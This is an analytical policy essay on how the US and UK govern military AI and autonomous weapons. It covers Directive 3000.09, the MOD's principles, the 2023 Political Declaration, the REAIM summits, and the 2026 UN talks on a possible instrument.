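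A targeting program might rank buildings as possible targets and send the list to an officer, who approves each strike. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to this software because it is not a weapon system on its own. If engineers build the same function into a weapon, the directive's testing requirements apply. The DoD's 2020 principles cover the software in both cases but do not require senior review.

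The Ministry of Defence's principles explicitly cover decision support, and the responsibility principle warns that sorting and filtering information for decision-makers can complicate human control. But the ministry's special condition applies only to weapons that themselves attack targets, so decision-support software is subject to the general principles alone. This matters because formal approval can be a very weak form of control. An officer who must clear 60 recommendations in an hour has a minute for each, and may know little about a building beyond what the software provides. A captain who sets tight limits on a missile defence system may well exercise more judgment than that officer.

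### The argument over definitions

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the new directive showed the DoD was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Other critics have focused on the wording. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, objected that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

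The DoD argues that a fixed level of human judgment would be wrong for many weapons, and the ship example supports this. The reviewers' checklist also gives the phrase some content, but outsiders have no record of how officials have applied it. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the US has developed lethal autonomous weapons at all, so there are no known decisions that show what "appropriate" has meant in practice. Congress gets more information, because the law requires an annual report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

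Britain has no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee on AI had already warned that without one the UK could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", Airforce Technology reported. On 1 December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution*. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* lists among the main conclusions that "ambitious, safe and responsible" must be put into practice.

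The committee found that the lack of an operational definition made it hard for the UK to form meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. It proposed a definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon close to the American one. Once activated, such a weapon can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and interception.

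The UK government refused in February 2024 and gave three reasons. It argued that international humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. It feared that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons, which would hurt British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine and adversaries were not showing similar restraint. It also objected that a definition based on what a weapon can do leaves out the controls on it, so a ban could cover a system whose users never allowed it to act autonomously.

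The last point is a good argument against banning every weapon that fits a definition, but a weak one against having a definition. The DoD has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 without banning any. It uses the definition to decide which projects senior officials must review, and then exempts the defensive systems that worry the British. The fear of a treaty is more serious, because a public definition could become a negotiating text. But without a definition, nobody outside the MOD can tell which weapons Annex C rules out, which makes its promise much less reassuring.

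Despite their dispute, both sides held that people must remain accountable for the use of weapons, and the government accepted that operators need training in a system's limits as well as in the law. Computer Weekly reported that peers were divided over the response, with some wanting much more caution and others less restraint.

### The unfinished American revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. The update must fit a policy that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum makes commanders accountable but does not mention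 the directive's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, and it does not require the DoD to keep or drop that standard.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that any update weakening safeguards or disrupting rigorous reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that adversaries could trick hastily fielded systems into causing an incident to get allies to restrict American bases or overflights. He asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June, among other things, how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, which the 2023 directive does not cover. In late July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions and keeping the basic approach.

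The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no updated directive appears to have been made public, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. The DoD may have finished the update without publishing it. By law it must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days. The president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and it is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

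Congress may write its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after the president's memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It would also make the phrase more specific by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, fall back safely to manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The DoD would keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

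The draft is not hostile to autonomous weapons, since the committee also urges the DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It could also restrict the loitering munition more than the directive does. Militaries want such weapons partly because they can keep working when an enemy jams communications, but a munition that has lost contact with its operator cannot receive an order to stop. The draft is not binding, but if Congress passed it unchanged, the DoD would have to decide whether a munition that can be supervised only while its radio link lasts is acceptable.

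## How far the British paper prepared the 2023 Political Declaration

Annex C and Directive 3000.09 bind only the countries that wrote them. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) also wanted its 2022 paper to have an effect abroad, and planned to make the five principles the core of Britain's approach to agreed international norms for military AI. A norm here is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding.

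For autonomous weapons, the Ministry of Defence favoured "norms of use and positive obligations" that would show how armed forces could use autonomy lawfully. It doubted that states could agree on technical definitions and worried that new technology would make agreed rules redundant or easy to get round. In its *Defence AI Strategy*, the ministry was open to codes of conduct and to new reporting or verification mechanisms. It also wanted international systems that could enforce norms and hold violators to account.

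Eight months after the paper, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary norms much like those the MOD had in mind. The claim that the British paper laid the groundwork for it could mean that American officials used the paper as a source, or that the paper aligned Britain, an important ally, with the American position before Washington asked for support. But Britain may have just been moving in the same direction as the United States, in which case "groundwork" is too strong a word.

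### What states agreed to

The US State Department unveiled the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). This first version had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists. The revised version, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023, has ten. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the revised text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration.

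The Declaration's measures cover legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, bias, care by personnel, auditing, training, testing and safeguards against failure. They apply to all military AI, including payroll and recruitment software. The Declaration adds nothing to a state's legal obligations and has no means of verification or enforcement, so it falls well short of what the MOD wanted in its strategy. Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures, but they only have to publish "appropriate information" about how they do so.

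According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, most of the changes between February and November came from negotiation over individual words. Some changes were substantive. States added a warning about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. They removed a clause on nuclear weapons and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. The final text calls only for "appropriate care", a weaker standard of human control over weapons than either British or American policy sets.

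At the end of October 2023, the State Department had still not announced any states endorsing the Political Declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Harris then announced 32. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an official report, put the number at 47 later in November. By March 2024 it had reached 54, including Britain, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At that meeting, the endorsing states planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, but not Britain.

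### Where the wording came from

The British paper came late among the allied policies that preceded the Declaration. The DoD had issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and its ethical principles in February 2020. In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Britain, as a member, had therefore accepted a common list eight months before it published a national one in June 2022. The DoD revised its directive in January 2023, and the Declaration followed three weeks later.

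| Declaration, November 2023 | Nearest British text, 2022 | Closest antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Named senior officials oversee AI across the department | Directive 3000.09: senior reviews before development and fielding |
| States take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Those responsible proactively mitigate unintended bias and harm | NATO's bias mitigation principle |
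| Methods, data sources, design and documentation are transparent to defence personnel, who can audit them | Officials can audit a system or its outputs | DoD's traceable principle |
| Users and approvers are trained to understand a system's capabilities and limits | Personnel are trained and have a context-specific understanding of their systems | British understanding principle and Directive 3000.09, about equally close |
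| Systems have explicit, well-defined uses and undergo testing within them throughout their lives | Systems perform within set parameters, which the MOD regularly reviews and tests | DoD's reliable principle |
| Safeguards include the ability to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system | People have defined means of control, with no explicit off switch | DoD's governable principle |

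The measure on bias seems to owe more to the DoD and NATO than to the British paper. In February it called for "deliberate" steps, the DoD's word. By November this had become "proactive", which echoes the British principle but is much closer to NATO's 2021 promise that "proactive steps will be taken to minimise any unintended bias". Steene and Jenks base the measure on the DoD's principle and note how similar NATO's is.

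The February draft asked states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles, which may also reflect the British paper's influence. The MOD had published its own approach and encouraged other countries to do the same. But the US, France and NATO had all published principles before Britain, and the word "publish" was gone from that measure by November.

Similar wording is weak evidence of British influence, because all these texts draw on international humanitarian law, common engineering practice and one another. Distinctively British ideas are a better test. Neither version of the Declaration has a principle of human-centricity or uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". If American officials had worked from the British paper, the Declaration would probably contain some trace of these. The November text does include a call for states to consider using AI to protect civilians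 better, which resembles the MOD's argument that refusing AI can be unethical. However, Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, had already made much the same case in May 2023.

### The nuclear clause

The 2022 paper does not mention nuclear weapons. The February draft's clause on them almost certainly came from another text that Britain had helped to write.

In its June 2022 strategy, the MOD urged other nuclear states to match its promise to keep nuclear weapons under human political control. On 29 July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers the information that reaches a leader, such as a warning of incoming missiles, as well as the decision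 itself.

The February draft repeated the July wording and applied it to all states. Directive 3000.09 did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop noted at the time, so the joint paper is the closest predecessor. It is unclear whether British officials proposed the wording. The three governments called it "consistent with long-standing policy", and a US commission on AI had already recommended in 2021 that states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

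States dropped the clause on nuclear weapons before November because, according to Depp, many signatories did not want to legitimise these weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Britain therefore endorsed a version without the passage to which it had most clearly contributed.

The commitment survived elsewhere. The 2024 REAIM summit adopted the July wording, and the Trump administration reaffirmed in May 2026 that a human would remain "in the loop" for American nuclear decisions. But there are still no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, including Britain, despite its encouragement to others in the strategy.

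### What "groundwork" amounts to

The best direct evidence of British involvement comes from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In March 2022 Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed principles and good practices. In May 2023 the same six countries and Poland submitted draft articles covering prohibited weapons, distinction, proportionality, precaution and accountability. They compiled the articles from conclusions the UN group had already accepted and meant them to clarify existing law, but the group did not adopt them.

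The first of these proposals came three months before the 2022 paper. Britain and the United States were therefore already working together on voluntary norms, and Britain had also accepted NATO's principles, so British support for such norms predated the paper. The paper gave British ministers a published policy that already met most of the Declaration's measures, which must have made endorsement easier. Britain did not publicly endorse the Declaration until the revised version appeared, but no other country had joined before then either, so the timing doesn't show reluctance.

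American officials have not credited the British paper. Steene and Jenks mention the DoD's principles, its directives, its 2022 implementation plan and NATO, but not the MOD. They say that "allies and partners" shared responsibility for the Declaration, but don't name any. British officials may well have helped negotiate the revised wording in 2023, but that would not be evidence that the 2022 paper influenced it.

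There is therefore only weak evidence that the paper was a source for the Declaration, and only slightly stronger evidence that it prepared Britain to sign. The evidence fits better with two close allies developing similar policies and sometimes drafting texts together. The DoD published its detailed plan for responsible AI in the same month as the British paper, so the Americans were not waiting for a British model.

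### The summits and the American retreat

Britain has continued to support voluntary norms. At The Hague in 2023, 57 government representatives, including those of Britain, the United States and China, agreed a "Call to Action" on responsible military AI. Britain co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul, where nearly 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*.

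The third summit, at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, was less successful. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's 20 principles at first. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers of the resulting document, "Pathways to Action", including Britain but neither the United States nor China. Norway and the Philippines, which Depp had wanted Washington to recruit for the Political Declaration, also endorsed it.

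Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, blame the low turnout partly on uncertainty about the great powers. Governments unsure how their relations with Washington will develop are reluctant to sign statements it may oppose. They suggest that middle powers should run the summits without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part, and should take over some of the training and support previously provided under the Declaration.

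That past tense seems justified, because the United States seems to have largely stopped promoting the Declaration, though it does not appear to have withdrawn it. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the Trump administration told a UN committee that America set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", but did not mention the Declaration. It also called attempts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". The State Department had already merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in the summer of 2025, as DiNanno (2026), the official in charge of them, told the Senate.

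Australia, which had endorsed the Declaration and joined both UN proposals, issued a policy on military AI in March 2026. Under the Declaration, states should adopt and implement principles, so a national policy is the kind of result its supporters hoped for. The timing alone does not show that the Declaration led to Australia's policy.

### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Supporters of voluntary norms can point to their speed and breadth. The revised Declaration gained dozens of endorsers within weeks and covers targeting software and logistics as well as weapons. UN negotiators have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition. Horowitz and Kahn argue that armed forces, which are already adopting AI, most need practical advice on using it safely. A voluntary text can also attract military powers that would refuse a treaty. The British and American governments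 add that international humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons.

Campaigners reply that such texts require very little. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) said the Declaration's commitments were among the weakest any state had proposed in UN discussions and included no new rules for autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was more favourable but reached a similar conclusion. Even Depp, who supports the Declaration, warns that a norm constrains nobody if the only states that sign up already follow it.

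Events since 2025 have strengthened the campaigners' case, because a new American administration could stop leading the Declaration without breaking any enforceable promise. A treaty would be harder to leave quietly, but it would bind only the states that joined. The countries most able to build autonomous weapons are among those most opposed to a treaty.

The UN talks require consensus and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that support grew in 2025 for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The phrase closely resembles the British standard, but the chair of the talks introduced it, and states had already agreed in 2019 that the right amount of control depends on context. It may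 therefore be a British success, but this is unproven.

A legal dispute lay behind the phrase. Austria and Pakistan held that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment, whereas the United States regarded control and judgment as useful guidance. The 2022 paper is closer to Austria and Pakistan, because the MOD says in Annex C that weapons without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy humanitarian law. But when 42 states, including France, Germany and Norway, declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, Britain did not join them, and neither did the United States.

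The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. When the convention's members met in Geneva that November, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a strongly pro-treaty account, describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 became a plan for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years and left open whether it would be binding.

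Neither account describes what the British delegation did, though under the consensus rule Britain must at least have allowed the decision. The result suits Britain's 2022 approach fairly well, because it keeps the talks in the forum that the MOD called its "primary avenue" and does not commit anyone to a ban. The United States and Russia can still block binding rules there. Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. If such talks began, Britain would have to decide whether to join a negotiation that its closest ally would probably boycott.
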